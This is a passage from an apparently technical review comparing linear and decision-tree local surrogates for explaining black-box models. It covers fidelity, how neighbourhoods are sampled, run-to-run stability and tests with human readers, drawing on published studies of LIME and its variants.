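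A difference of one review in 100 is negligible. The tree was much smaller, using about nine features on average against the linear surrogate's 146. But in addition to the words themselves, Ranjbar and Safabakhsh gave the tree two features that the linear surrogate lacked, the numbers of positive and negative words in the text. The test was also easy for both surrogates, since most small edits leave a review's sentiment unchanged. When nearly all the altered versions have the same label as the original, a surrogate can get the original right without identifying any important words. Ranjbar and Safabakhsh included antonyms because some of the labels had to change.

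Li and colleagues ran their text experiment on 2,000 book reviews, with two simple black boxes, a logistic regression and a decision tree. They report results for four sample sizes, from 5 to 400.

| Black box | Linear R² | Tree R² |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.91 to 0.92 | above 0.99 |
| Decision tree | 0.49 to 0.61 | above 0.99 |

The second row is unsurprising, since a tree surrogate can copy a decision tree. The first row is harder to explain, because a logistic regression is close to the ideal black box for a linear surrogate. The regression's score is a sum over words, which a small tree approximates badly.

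For a text with only ten words, however, a tree of depth 10 would be exact, because it has room for a leaf for every combination of present and absent words. Li and colleagues followed the design of an experiment in the original LIME paper, in which Ribeiro and colleagues restricted both black boxes to at most ten words per text. If Li and colleagues did the same, their surrogates could act as lookup tables, like the complete trees for images.

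Li and colleagues also evaluated the explanations without using R². They took the ten words most important to each black box and measured what share of those present in a text the explanation recovered. When the black box was a decision tree, the best result was about 97%, achieved both by a version of Tilia that combines ten runs and by ordinary LIME, whose R² was only 0.53. Li and colleagues stress that higher fidelity tends to go with better recovery of the important words, but here Tilia's almost perfect fit did not help it recover more of them than LIME's linear surrogate.

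### How much depends on the black box

The next table groups the results by type of black box and includes two rows from Sokol and Flach's experiments on tabular data for comparison. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because the studies use different copies, tree sizes and measures.

| Black box | Data | Score | Linear | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forests | 8 tables (Li and colleagues) | mean R² | 0.51 | 0.82 |
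| Decision tree | book reviews (Li and colleagues) | R² | 0.49–0.61 | above 0.99 |
| Three tree-based models and nearest neighbours | network traffic (Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene) | R² | as low as 0.05 | about 1.00 in most settings |
| Logistic regression | book reviews (Li and colleagues) | R² | 0.91–0.92 | above 0.99 |
| Logistic regression | Wine (Sokol and Flach) | loss (lower is better) | 0.029 | 0.008 |
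| Neural networks, four hidden layers | 8 tables (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos) | mean R² | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Neural network | Forest Covertypes (Sokol and Flach) | loss (lower is better) | 0.059 | 0.006 |
| Neural networks, two hidden layers | 4 tables (Ranjbar and Safabakhsh) | mean label agreement | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| XLNet | film reviews (Ranjbar and Safabakhsh) | label agreement | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The linear surrogates average an R² of 0.51 on both Li and colleagues' forests and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos' neural networks. Replacing them with trees raises the average by 0.31 on the forests but only 0.09 on the networks. Most of the 0.09 comes from the California Housing dataset. Without it, the averages on the networks are 0.54 for the linear surrogates and 0.56 for the trees, because the trees' two large losses nearly cancel their five remaining wins.

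Both studies include Iris, so their results can be compared on the same dataset. The tree raised R² from 0.43 to 0.99 on the forest and from 0.55 to 0.78 on the neural network. The gain was about two and a half times as large when the black box was made of trees, though the sampling and the tree sizes may also have differed.

The type of black box therefore seems to explain much of the gains, but not all, because trees also fitted several neural networks much better than linear surrogates did, on both tables and images. The clearest cases on tables are California Housing, where the tree's depth is unknown, and Forest Covertypes, where the size limit allowed billions of leaves. None of these experiments establishes that a tree small enough to read fits neural networks better than a linear surrogate does on tabular data.

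Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, ran a better-controlled test of the black box's influence, but with a different non-linear surrogate. They explained random forests of 200 trees and neural networks with three hidden layers of 100 units on the same five data sets. They compared a linear surrogate with a spline, which joins straight pieces at chosen points and so can bend. For both surrogates, they drew the copies from the same kind of ball around the instance and measured the typical error in probability on 50,000 copies. The results below are for LIME's default kernel width.

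| Data set | Forest, linear | Forest, spline | Network, linear | Network, spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
| Credit | 0.145 | 0.090 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| Liver patients | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.297 | 0.269 |

On the forests, the spline reduced the error by 38% on average. On the networks, it reduced the error by only about 4% on average, and on the breast cancer data it was worse than the linear surrogate. With a kernel width of 0.3, which gives a much smaller neighbourhood, the average reductions were about 51% for the forests and 34% for the networks. The spline's flexibility therefore helped more on the forests at both widths, but the gap between forests and networks was roughly half as large in the smaller neighbourhood.

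On average, the linear surrogates' errors were more than twice as large on the networks as on the forests. Much improvement was therefore possible on the networks at the default width, but the spline achieved little of it. A nonlinear surrogate may not be able to fit the nonlinearity of a particular network, and the same is true of trees.

*SymTorch* (2026) also leaves out trees. It compares LIME's linear surrogate with formulas found by an automated search, using neural networks trained on eight tabular data sets. At five points per data set, the formulas matched the networks much more closely than the linear surrogates did. This is further evidence that linear surrogates miss structure in neural networks, but a formula can contain smooth curves that a tree can only approximate with steps.

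A simple experiment would train a forest and a neural network on the same data, fit a linear surrogate and a CART tree to the same perturbed copies of each instance, limit the tree to a readable number of leaves, and score both surrogates on new perturbed copies. None of the studies above does all of this.

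## How the choice of neighbourhood and score affects the comparison

Ranjbar and Safabakhsh found linear surrogates more faithful than trees, while Bouyahia and Kalogeratos mostly found the opposite, although both teams explained neural networks trained on tabular data. These results need not conflict, because the teams sampled different neighbourhoods and used different scores. In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) reviewed several surrogate methods and concluded that they extract different information from the black box, so their explanations generally can't be compared.

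"Fidelity" also has more than one meaning. Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, uses "adherence" for how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's, and reserves "fidelity" for whether the surrogate finds the features that the black box uses.

### Four ways to score the match

Label agreement measures only whether the surrogate and the black box give the same class to each explained instance. R² on the fitting copies compares their outputs on the copies used to fit the surrogate. R² or squared error on fresh copies compares them on new copies from the same neighbourhood. Error within a fixed radius also uses new copies, but these come from a ball whose size the evaluator sets independently of the fitting.

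Label agreement and R² can rank two surrogates in opposite orders. Suppose a black box gives four inputs the probabilities below, and inputs with probabilities above 0.5 count as positive.

| | Outputs | Same class | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.55, 0.65, 0.85, 0.95 | | |
| Constant surrogate | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Close surrogate | 0.48, 0.66, 0.86, 0.96 | 3 of 4 | 0.95 |

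Where the black box gives every point in the neighbourhood the same label, a constant surrogate agrees on every label but doesn't explain anything. Squared error has a different fault, because the same value can mean a good or a poor fit depending on the variance of the black box's outputs. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to an R² of 0.9 if that variance is 0.1, and to an R² of 0 if it is 0.01.

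Scores on the fitting copies favour large trees. For the earlier sum of ten continuous features, a tree of depth 10 that cuts every feature once in the middle leaves a quarter of the variance inside its 1,024 leaves. If each leaf holds a single fitting copy, the tree reproduces all the fitting outputs exactly. But a fresh copy gets the output of another random copy from the same leaf, and the expected squared difference between the two outputs is twice the variance inside the leaf. With *m* fitting copies per leaf, the expected R² is about 1 − 0.25(1 − 1/*m*) on the fitting copies and 1 − 0.25(1 + 1/*m*) on fresh ones.

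| Fitting copies per leaf | R² on fitting copies | R² on fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

LIME's default of 5,000 copies gives about five per leaf. A linear surrogate with ten weights scores 1 in every cell. The gap would be wider for a real CART tree, because it also chooses its cuts to suit the copies it is fitted to. The preprint version of *LIMETREE* suggests overfitting the tree to the local sample for tabular data to make fidelity high enough. Testing whether that helps requires copies that were not used to fit the tree.

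The comparison also depends on how the score weights the copies. LIME fits its surrogate with weights, but the R² that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos define counts every copy equally. In the "not good" example, the linear surrogate fitted with LIME's default text weights has an R² above 0.99 if the score uses the same weights. With equal weights, its R² is about −0.03, because it predicts 1.1 for the empty text, where the network outputs 0.5. The depth-2 tree has an R² of 1 in both cases, so changing only the score's weights turns a near tie into a clear win for the tree.

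Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found a similar reversal between two kinds of linear surrogate, both with five nonzero weights. They explained neural networks on ten rows from each of 16 tabular data sets and gave every method the same copies. One kind of surrogate came from LIME, and the other had to match the network's output exactly at the instance. LIME missed the exact output in all 160 cases, but its average error over the neighbourhood was often slightly lower.

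The order reversed when Koriche and colleagues used a score they call relevance error. They take the copies to which the surrogate gives the same output as the instance, and measure how much the network's outputs on those copies differ from its output on the instance. For an if-then rule about a class, this is the share of copies that satisfy the rule but that the network puts in another class. One could therefore use relevance error to compare path rules directly with linear surrogates, but Koriche and colleagues tested no trees.

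### How local the default neighbourhood is

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe how the standard program samples a table with numerical columns. To make each copy of the instance, it picks one of four bins at random in every column, regardless of the instance's own bin, and draws a value from the chosen bin. The squared distance between a copy and the instance is the number of columns in which their bins differ.

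The default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, *d*. A copy that differs in *m* columns therefore has the weight

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{2\,(0.75\sqrt d)^2}\right)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{8m}{9d}\right)$$

A copy that matches in every column has a weight of 1. A typical copy differs in three quarters of the columns and has a weight of 0.51, and one that differs in every column still has a weight of 0.41. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out that binning before sampling makes the copies resemble a global neighbourhood more than a local one. The weights counterbalance this, as the paper adds, but only weakly at the default width.

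A narrower kernel helps only until the neighbourhood shrinks to the box of bins that contains the instance. All copies in that box have a distance of zero and the full weight of 1, however much their raw values differ.

Experiments by Shrestha and colleagues show how much the sampling can matter. Their linear surrogate came from LEMON, a variant of LIME that samples copies from a ball around the input. They also tested ordinary LIME, which samples the whole feature space and then weights the samples. On their five neural networks at LIME's default width, the typical error in probability averaged 0.57 for LIME and 0.25 for LEMON. Replacing LEMON's linear model with a spline reduced LEMON's error only to 0.24.

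LIME's error of 0.57 is higher than the error from predicting 0.5 everywhere, which can't exceed 0.5. The test favoured LEMON, because the test copies came from the same kind of ball as the copies used to fit LEMON's surrogate. Even so, changing the sampling had a far larger effect here than changing the type of surrogate.

### Sampling around the decision boundary

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, argue that a surrogate for a classifier should describe the part of the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, that is nearest the point being explained. On the "two moons" data, LIME drew lines with similar slopes for three points, although the boundary ran in a different direction near each one. Features that matter across the whole data set had hidden those that matter locally.

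Laugel and colleagues' method, Local Surrogate, generates points in a growing sphere around the instance until one of them gets a different class. It then samples evenly in a ball around that point and fits a linear model to the samples. To score the linear model, Laugel and colleagues draw new points in a small ball around the original instance and compute the AUC. This is the probability that the linear model ranks a random point of one class above a random point of the other, and it is 0.5 for a model that ranks points at random.

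| Data set | LIME, default width | LIME, narrower kernel | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

A narrower kernel was nearly enough with two features but helped little on the real data sets. AUC depends only on the order of the surrogate's outputs, so a surrogate can have a perfect AUC even if it predicts "probabilities" of 3 and 4. AUC also requires both classes in the ball, so it cannot be used to assess an explanation far from any decision boundary.

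All the black boxes were random forests. Laugel and colleagues consider this unimportant because the methods work with any classifier, but the earlier results on forests and networks make it doubtful that the gain would be the same size for neural networks. They also didn't test trees as local explanations. Near a boundary, the comparison between trees and linear models would probably depend on whether the boundary runs parallel to a feature axis, as it did for the step across a square.

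### Copies that could not exist

Sampling each column independently produces rows that no real data set would contain. In an extreme case, Koriche and colleagues turned each numerical column into four yes/no inputs, one per bin, and flipped every input independently. In their main setting, each input flips with probability 0.27, which leaves a column in exactly one bin only about 40% of the time. On the California Housing data, with eight such columns, fewer than one copy in a thousand describes a possible district. The others have, for example, an income in two bins at once or in none. The scores therefore measure the network almost entirely on inputs unlike any in its training data.

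Other methods stay closer to the data. *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* takes the real rows nearest to the instance and uses a generative neural network to produce similar ones. The choice of neighbourhood can reverse the ranking of surrogates, as it did when Tilia's trees mostly did worse than linear surrogates on copies that respected causal relations. A drawback of realistic copies is that if two columns always rise and fall together in them, neither a tree nor a linear model can show which of the two the black box uses.

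### What binning hides from a linear surrogate

For each column, the input to LIME's linear surrogate records only whether a copy lies in the instance's bin, not which other bin it lies in. Suppose the black box returns the value of one column, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A linear surrogate fitted to the raw value is exact, but one fitted to LIME's input can predict only one number inside the instance's bin and one number outside it. With equal weights on the copies, its R² is 0.56 if the instance lies in the lowest or highest quarter and 0.06 if it lies in a middle quarter.

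The sign of the weight also changes, from negative for an instance in the second quarter to positive for one in the third, although the black box has the same slope everywhere. The weight correctly measures how the output in the instance's bin compares with the output elsewhere, rather than the slope.

A tree that splits the raw column into four leaves has an R² of 0.94 on the same function, and a linear model with a separate weight for each bin would have the same R². A tree that received only LIME's single input would do no better than LIME, with an R² of 0.56 or 0.06. Part of Tilia's lead over LIME may come from this difference in inputs.

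*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares using one set of bins for every row to segmenting one photograph and then applying the same outline to unrelated photographs. This is a good reason to avoid fixed bins, but a linear surrogate can avoid them as well as a tree can, by using the raw columns.

### Choosing the surrogate for each instance

Adapted Post-hoc Explanations (APE), a method published in 2022 that Delaunay describes at length in his thesis, examines the boundary first and then decides which kind of surrogate to fit. For tables it works as follows:

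1. It generates 2,000 altered copies close to the instance. If any of them gets a different class, it halves the search radius until none does. It then enlarges the radius step by step until a copy with a different class appears. The closest such copy marks the nearest point of the boundary.
2. It samples new copies around that point, out to the distance of the original instance, so that the sample contains both classes.
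3. It tests whether the copies with the instance's class form a single cluster, and whether the remaining copies do.
4. It takes equal numbers from both classes, adds any real rows in the region, and checks whether every point's nearest neighbour has the same class as the point itself.
5. If the sample passes both tests, APE fits a linear surrogate around the boundary point and widens the region for as long as accuracy does not fall. If not, it returns either a tree of depth 3 or less or a single if-then rule, together with one counterfactual for each cluster of copies from the other class.

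The cluster test guards against cases where several stretches of boundary surround the instance. On the two-moons data, Delaunay shows a point with three clusters around it. Linear surrogates fitted at two of these clusters gave weights of 0.79 and −0.53 to the first feature, so either surrogate alone would be misleading. The nearest-neighbour check is a less convincing test of whether a straight line can separate the classes. It can accept a gently curved boundary, and it rejects a straight one whenever two copies on opposite sides are each other's nearest neighbours.

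Delaunay tested APE on 12 tabular data sets with five types of black box, including a neural network, and explained 100 instances in each setting. The linear surrogate's accuracy on held-out copies was on average 0.124 higher where APE recommended it than where it did not. For the neural network, the gap averaged 0.11 over the seven data sets that had scores for both groups. On three text data sets, the gap was mostly 0.02 or less for neural networks, and for the language model BERT on news articles, accuracy was lower where APE recommended the linear surrogate (0.925 against 0.965).

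APE can reject a linear surrogate that fits well. On the Mortality data, it rejected linear surrogates for all 100 of the neural network's predictions, even though those surrogates had an average accuracy of 1.00.

APE, which chooses between linear surrogates and rules, raised accuracy by an average of 0.21 over always using LIME or Local Surrogate. Delaunay did not compare APE with always using a tree, so the gain may come from using rules and trees rather than from choosing well. Some of the linear scores are also puzzlingly low, down to 0.22 on a two-class data set, where guessing would give about 0.5. Such values would be less surprising for R² than for accuracy. If the linear scores are R², the gain of 0.21 compares two different measures.

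### Size, fidelity and coverage

A single fidelity score also doesn't show how large the surrogate had to be. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) plot the accuracy of a surrogate tree against its size in *Understanding surrogate explanations*. In their example, a tree of depth 5 with seven leaves matches 92% of a black box's labels over the whole range of the data. Over a smaller region, a tree of that size can do at least as well, or a smaller tree can reach the same accuracy. They call the size of the region "coverage" and treat it as a third quantity to report, because almost any simple model is accurate over a tiny region, but the explanation then hardly applies outside it.

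In experiments on neural networks with two inputs, surrogate decision trees with no size limit became smaller as the region being explained shrank. For a linear surrogate on the two-moons data, the weight of one feature was positive in the widest region and negative in narrower ones. The researchers recommend showing users a range of regions instead of searching for the right one, which seems sensible when the sign of a feature's weight depends on the region chosen.

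Poyiadzi and colleagues did not plot trees and linear models together, but the earlier example of *x*² around 1 shows what such a plot would look like. A line takes two numbers to write down, a tree with two leaves takes three (a threshold and two predictions), and a tree with four leaves takes seven. At a radius of 2, the best two-leaf tree has an R² of 0.80, about the same as the line, and the four-leaf tree does better than both. At a radius of 0.5, the two-leaf tree's R² falls to 0.76, and even the four-leaf tree is less accurate than the line, despite being longer.

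### Matching the network without its accuracy

*Faithful to What?*, in which Eshbaugh fitted linear surrogates to whole data sets, raises a more basic objection to fidelity. A surrogate can match most of a network's output and still miss the part that makes the network better than a simple model. On medical insurance costs, the linear surrogate reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but explained only 67% of the variance in the real costs. The network explained 87% of the variance in the real costs, and an ordinary linear regression trained on those costs explained 78%.

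The argument is sound in principle, because the 8% of the output that the surrogate missed is about as large as the network's 9-point lead over the regression and could contain all of it. The drop to 67% is harder to accept. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits on the same data, the gap between 67% and 78% would imply that a linear correction could raise the network from 87% to 98%. That is implausible, so part of the gap probably comes from the fitting procedure or from differences between samples.

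In the housing data, the surrogate's R² against the network's predictions was about 0.65 both for middle-income districts and for the richest tenth of districts, which were excluded from the network's training data. Yet the surrogate predicted real prices much worse than the network in the middle-income districts and better than the network in the richest ones. The fidelity score therefore gave no sign that the network had become unreliable in the richest districts.

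The objection applies to local surrogates when someone uses them to learn what drives real costs, and it applies equally to trees and linear models. It does not make fidelity the wrong goal, because LIME is meant to describe what the network does, including its mistakes. A surrogate that predicted real costs better than the network does would describe the network poorly. Eshbaugh's test is also hard to repeat locally because altered copies have no real outcomes, so one would need enough real rows close to the instance.

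### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison requires more than fitting both surrogates to the same copies and scoring them on new ones, as in the experiment suggested for tables. Both surrogates should also explain the same output, whether a label, a probability or the logarithm of a probability ratio. They should receive the same inputs, either raw columns or the same bins, and the same weights on the copies. An experimenter who tunes the tree's depth should also tune the number of weights in the linear surrogate, using copies that play no part in the final score.

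A comparison should vary both the radius and the size of the surrogate, because either can determine which model scores better. It could then plot R² on fresh copies against the amount a reader has to read, with one curve per radius. That amount could be, for example, the number of weights for the linear surrogate, and the number of leaves or of conditions on one path for the tree. The plot should also include a constant prediction, since it would have scored well on several of the measures above.

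## Whether repeated runs give the same explanation

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so a second run on the same prediction can give a different explanation. *OptiLIME* (2020) identifies this randomness as the major source of LIME's instability. When Li and colleagues explained a random forest's predictions on Iris, two runs gave identical weights only when they used the same random seeds. With a new sample, a linear surrogate's weights all shift slightly, while a tree's questions tend either to stay the same or to change abruptly.

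### How linear weights vary

The weights of a linear surrogate depend on averages over the copies, so their random error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. This error also depends on how well the surrogate fits. The black box always gives the same output for the same copy, so if that output were an exact weighted sum of the features, any reasonably varied sample would yield the same weights. In the "not good" example, the equally weighted linear surrogate misses every output by 0.15. If a program draws *n* copies at random from the four combinations, the weight of "good" is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.3/√*n*, which is 0.03 for 100 copies and 0.004 for 5,000.

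Correlated features make the weights vary more between runs. If two columns rise and fall together in the copies, the linear fit estimates their joint effect well but each column's share of it poorly. A correlation of ρ multiplies the variance of each weight by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 5 for a correlation of 0.9 and 50 for 0.99. LIME's default sampling of tables mostly avoids the problem because it draws each column independently.

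Two theorems guarantee that the weights settle around a limit as the number of copies grows, but neither gives a practical estimate of how many copies are needed. For *d* image segments, the bound in *What does LIME really see in images?* grows with *d*⁷, which is about 2 million for eight segments. The bound in *GLIME* (2023) grows with *d*⁵2^(4*d*), or about 10¹⁴, before other factors. These bounds are numbers of copies that are certainly enough, but far fewer may be sufficient.

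### When a split flips

In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) worked out when CART chooses the same split on a fresh sample. The best split's lead over a rival varies from sample to sample, by an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. If the lead is several times larger than this variation, the split stays the same; otherwise the rival may win on the next sample. If a new sample of 1,000 copies would reverse the choice 16% of the time, reducing this to 5% takes about 2,700 copies, and reducing it to 1% takes about 5,500. If the lead is half as large, all three sample sizes quadruple.

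If a split changes between runs, everything below it can change too, because each branch then holds different copies. Lower splits are also chosen using fewer copies. With LIME's default of 5,000 copies, CART uses about 625 to choose the fourth split on a path if the first three divide the copies evenly.

Zhou and colleagues built a five-level tree 100 times to imitate the same random forest on simulated data with five features. At each split, the program added copies until the choice of split looked reliable, up to a cap. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the cap was a million copies per split. On a depression questionnaire with 88 questions, 86 of 100 trees had the same structure with a cap of 500,000. These were global trees, and identical structure is a strict standard, so a local tree with two or three splits may need far fewer copies. In the simulation, the trees matched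 about 95% of the forest's labels, and raising the cap hardly changed that figure. Trees with different structures can therefore fit equally well, so a fidelity score can't be used to detect the instability.

Repeated runs can split on the same feature but at different thresholds. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) treats the stability of the feature and the stability of the threshold as separate levels. By its formula, about 150 copies are enough to place a threshold within 1% of a column's range 95% of the time. This should hold where the network's output changes in a sharp step, but where the output changes gradually, many thresholds are almost equally good and the chosen one can vary more.

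### Short linear explanations have the same problem

When the function being explained is the sum of ten present/absent features with equal weights, agreement between runs depends largely on whether the explanation has to select among the features. A linear surrogate with all ten weights gives practically the same explanation in every run. In CART, all ten features tie for the first split, so two runs choose the same one only one time in ten. A common measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of features that two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. The path rules of two depth-4 trees would have an average index of 0.27. A linear surrogate limited to four features has the same average, because it also has to select among equally weighted features.

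This agrees with a classical result in statistics. *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection* (Breiman, 1996) calls a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can greatly change the models it produces. It classes CART and choosing a subset of features for linear regression as unstable, and ridge regression as stable. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) likewise cites a result that sparser linear models are less stable. It adds that combining many trees, the traditional way to stabilise them, makes them harder to interpret.

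In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured how consistently LIME selects the same features across runs, using the lasso for selection. One black box was a formula with five inputs, chosen so that the second and third most important inputs nearly tied, as did the fourth and fifth. Over 20 runs with 1,000 perturbed copies each, the average Jaccard index of the top features was 1.00 for the first feature, 0.82 for the first two, 1.00 for three, 0.79 for four and 1.00 for all five. The index fell below 1.00 only when the cut-off separated two nearly tied features.

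Explanations of a neural network were much less stable. The network used 600 inputs from hospital records to predict sepsis, and the index for the top five features was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. S-LIME raised these to 1.00 and 0.78 by using more copies, up to a cap of 100,000, though more copies cannot settle an exact tie between features.

### The argument for trees

Li and colleagues argue that Tilia's trees should be more stable than LIME's linear surrogates. They say that ridge weights can vary greatly when features are correlated or the data are noisy. They also say that a tree keeps its best split as long as that split's margin over the alternatives exceeds the change caused by resampling, and that this stability extends to the splits below it.

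The statement about margins is correct but conditional, and the argument does not show that the margins are usually large enough. CART is unstable exactly when they are too small. Correlation between columns does not favour trees either. If two columns are nearly identical, splitting on either one reduces the error by about the same amount, so the columns that make ridge weights fluctuate also produce near-ties for CART.

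Their own results include a relevant test. Correlation should hurt the linear surrogate most with CALIME, because its copies keep the dependencies between columns. The table gives the average Jaccard distance between explanations (1 minus the Jaccard index), so lower values mean more consistent explanations. Each explanation was repeated with five seeds, and the averages are taken over 20 groups of test rows, one for each class that had rows to explain.

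| Sampling method | Linear surrogate | Tree surrogate | Groups in which the tree was more stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.24 | 0.22 | 11 of 20 |
| BayLIME | 0.25 | 0.20 | 13 of 20 |
| S-LIME | 0.24 | 0.26 | 11 of 20 |
| CALIME | 0.24 | 0.42 | 6 of 20 |
| DLIME | 0.66 | 0.64 | 17 of 20 |

With CALIME, the tree was much less stable than the linear surrogate, contrary to the argument. With LIME, BayLIME and S-LIME, the differences are small on average and depend on the data set. With LIME's sampling, the tree was more stable on Iris and on the three data sets with at least 100 features, but less stable on Phoneme, on Ionosphere and for three of the five classes with results on Glass. The tree may be more stable on the data sets with many features because of feature selection, since LIME's software lists ten features by default and the linear surrogate has to choose them from 100 or more.

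The DLIME row is hard to explain because DLIME draws no random copies, so repeated runs should give identical explanations and a distance of 0. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos found perfect stability for DLIME on all eight of their data sets. Something other than the copies must have varied between Li and colleagues' runs, and it may have affected the other rows too.

The scoring also favours the tree. Li and colleagues reduce importances to signs and two levels before comparing them. Tilia's signs depend only on the class, so the tree's explanations can't differ in sign between runs, while a linear surrogate's can.

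### Two formulas in one comparison

Ranjbar and Safabakhsh chose one random instance from each data set and explained it with 20 seeds. They scored both surrogates with the Jaccard index, but on different sets of features. For the linear surrogate, they compared the strongest 25% of positive coefficients across runs, did the same for the negative ones, and averaged the two scores. For the tree, they compared all the features it used.

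A tree that uses nearly every feature scores high this way, regardless of how it uses them. In the ten-feature sum, each random depth-4 tree would use about nine of the ten features somewhere in the tree, which gives an index of about 0.8, although the trees' path rules score only 0.27.

The next table estimates how much of the tree-ALIME scores could come from size alone. Two random sets of *k* features out of *N* have an index of roughly *k*/(2*N* − *k*). The estimates use the average feature counts that Ranjbar and Safabakhsh report and assume that half of the linear surrogate's features were positive and half negative.

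| Data set | Features used by the tree | Chance index, tree | Chance index, linear | More stable in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 25.15 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.11 | linear with few copies, then the tree improved |
| Hepatitis | 14.3 of 19 | 0.60 | 0.13 | both improved with more copies |
| Liver patients | 9.29 of 10 | 0.87 | 0.14 | tree |
| Adult | 16.9 of 105 | 0.09 | 0.06 | linear, by a wide margin |

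The tree's higher score on liver patients is therefore almost no evidence that it is more stable, since two sets of nine features out of ten always have an index of at least 0.8. Ranjbar and Safabakhsh attribute the tree's rising score on breast cancer to its growing number of features. Adult is the only one of these data sets where the number of features does little to raise either surrogate's score, and the linear surrogate was far more stable there.

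On the IMDb reviews, the tree gave more consistent explanations than the linear surrogate even though it was much smaller, so size cannot explain the result. But the tree's two extra features, the counts of positive and negative words, exist in every run, while some of the linear surrogate's words may have been inserted at random in one run and not the next. Ranjbar and Safabakhsh conclude that the result depends on the data set and that neither method is superior, although they claim significant results on stability in their abstract.

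### Scores close to 1

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared whole lists of feature importances by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. When the black boxes were neural networks, the similarity ranged from 0.980 to 0.999 for the linear surrogate and from 0.961 to 0.999 for the CART surrogate. It was slightly higher for the linear surrogate on five data sets, slightly higher for the tree on one, and equal on two.

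Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest entries and can miss a change in which feature a tree splits on first. If a tree gives two features 51% and 49% of the importance in one run and the reverse in the next, the similarity is 0.999, even if the first split has changed. Tree importances are never negative, so their similarity cannot fall below 0, whereas linear model weights with opposite signs can score as low as −1.

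The spreads may be more informative than the averages. On breast cancer, the tree's score is 0.986 ± 0.103 and the linear surrogate's is 0.997 ± 0.003. If the spread is a standard deviation over instances, the tree's figures would fit a case where about 98% of explanations never change and 2% change almost completely, with a similarity near 0.2. This could happen if the best split is usually clearly better than the alternatives but occasionally nearly ties with one. Confirming the pattern would require the scores for individual instances.

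### What a common measure would need

A fair measure would compare explanations of the same size and kind. One could take the *k* strongest features of the linear surrogate, with their signs, and the *k* conditions of a path rule, with their directions. Conditions on the same column could count as equal if their thresholds are within a set distance of each other. The order of the conditions should not matter, because "income below 900 and age below 25" is the same rule in either order. The score should also be adjusted for the agreement expected between random choices of the same size.

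A second measure could compare predictions instead of features. An experimenter would fit each surrogate on two separate samples and measure how much the two versions' predictions differ on a third. This works for any model, but two trees with different structures would count as stable if they made similar predictions, as the trees imitating the random forest did. The measure can therefore only supplement a comparison of the explanations readers see.

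The experiment should cover many instances and several sample sizes. Besides the average, it should report the share of instances whose explanation changed, since a few changed trees barely affect the average. It should also report fidelity. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos remark that near-perfect stability often results from an inflexible surrogate, and that a constant prediction would be perfectly stable. In their tests on California Housing, DLIME's explanations never changed, but its R² was only 0.26.

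## Experiments with human readers

Researchers test the readability of explanations separately, because fidelity and stability do not measure it. They ask people to rate how clear an explanation is, or give them a task they can do well only if they understand it. The usual task is simulation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how well a person can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person changes the input to get a different output.

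### Two tests of local surrogates

Ranjbar and Safabakhsh tested tree-ALIME, their tree-based variant of LIME, with human readers. They chose 20 rows or reviews at random from each of five data sets. They showed the linear surrogate as a list of its largest weights, up to five of each sign, and the tree surrogate as a whole tree with a depth of at most 5. Evaluators familiar with machine learning rated the clarity of each explanation from 1 to 5, and rated the trees higher on all five data sets.

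The evaluators then used the explanation and the data to guess each label. The table gives the share of correct guesses. The last column gives the share of the most common class in the full data set, which is roughly the score someone would get by always guessing that class.

| Data set | Linear surrogate | Tree surrogate | Most common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
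| Hepatitis | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Liver patients | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Adult | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Film reviews | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The evaluators guessed better with the tree on four of the five data sets, by 22 to 35 percentage points, but they clearly beat the figures in the last column only on Adult and the film reviews. This second comparison is rough, because a random sample of 20 can have a different mix of classes from the full data. The linear surrogate's 0.37 is odd, because flipping a coin would average 0.50. Some evaluators may have misread the signs of the weights.

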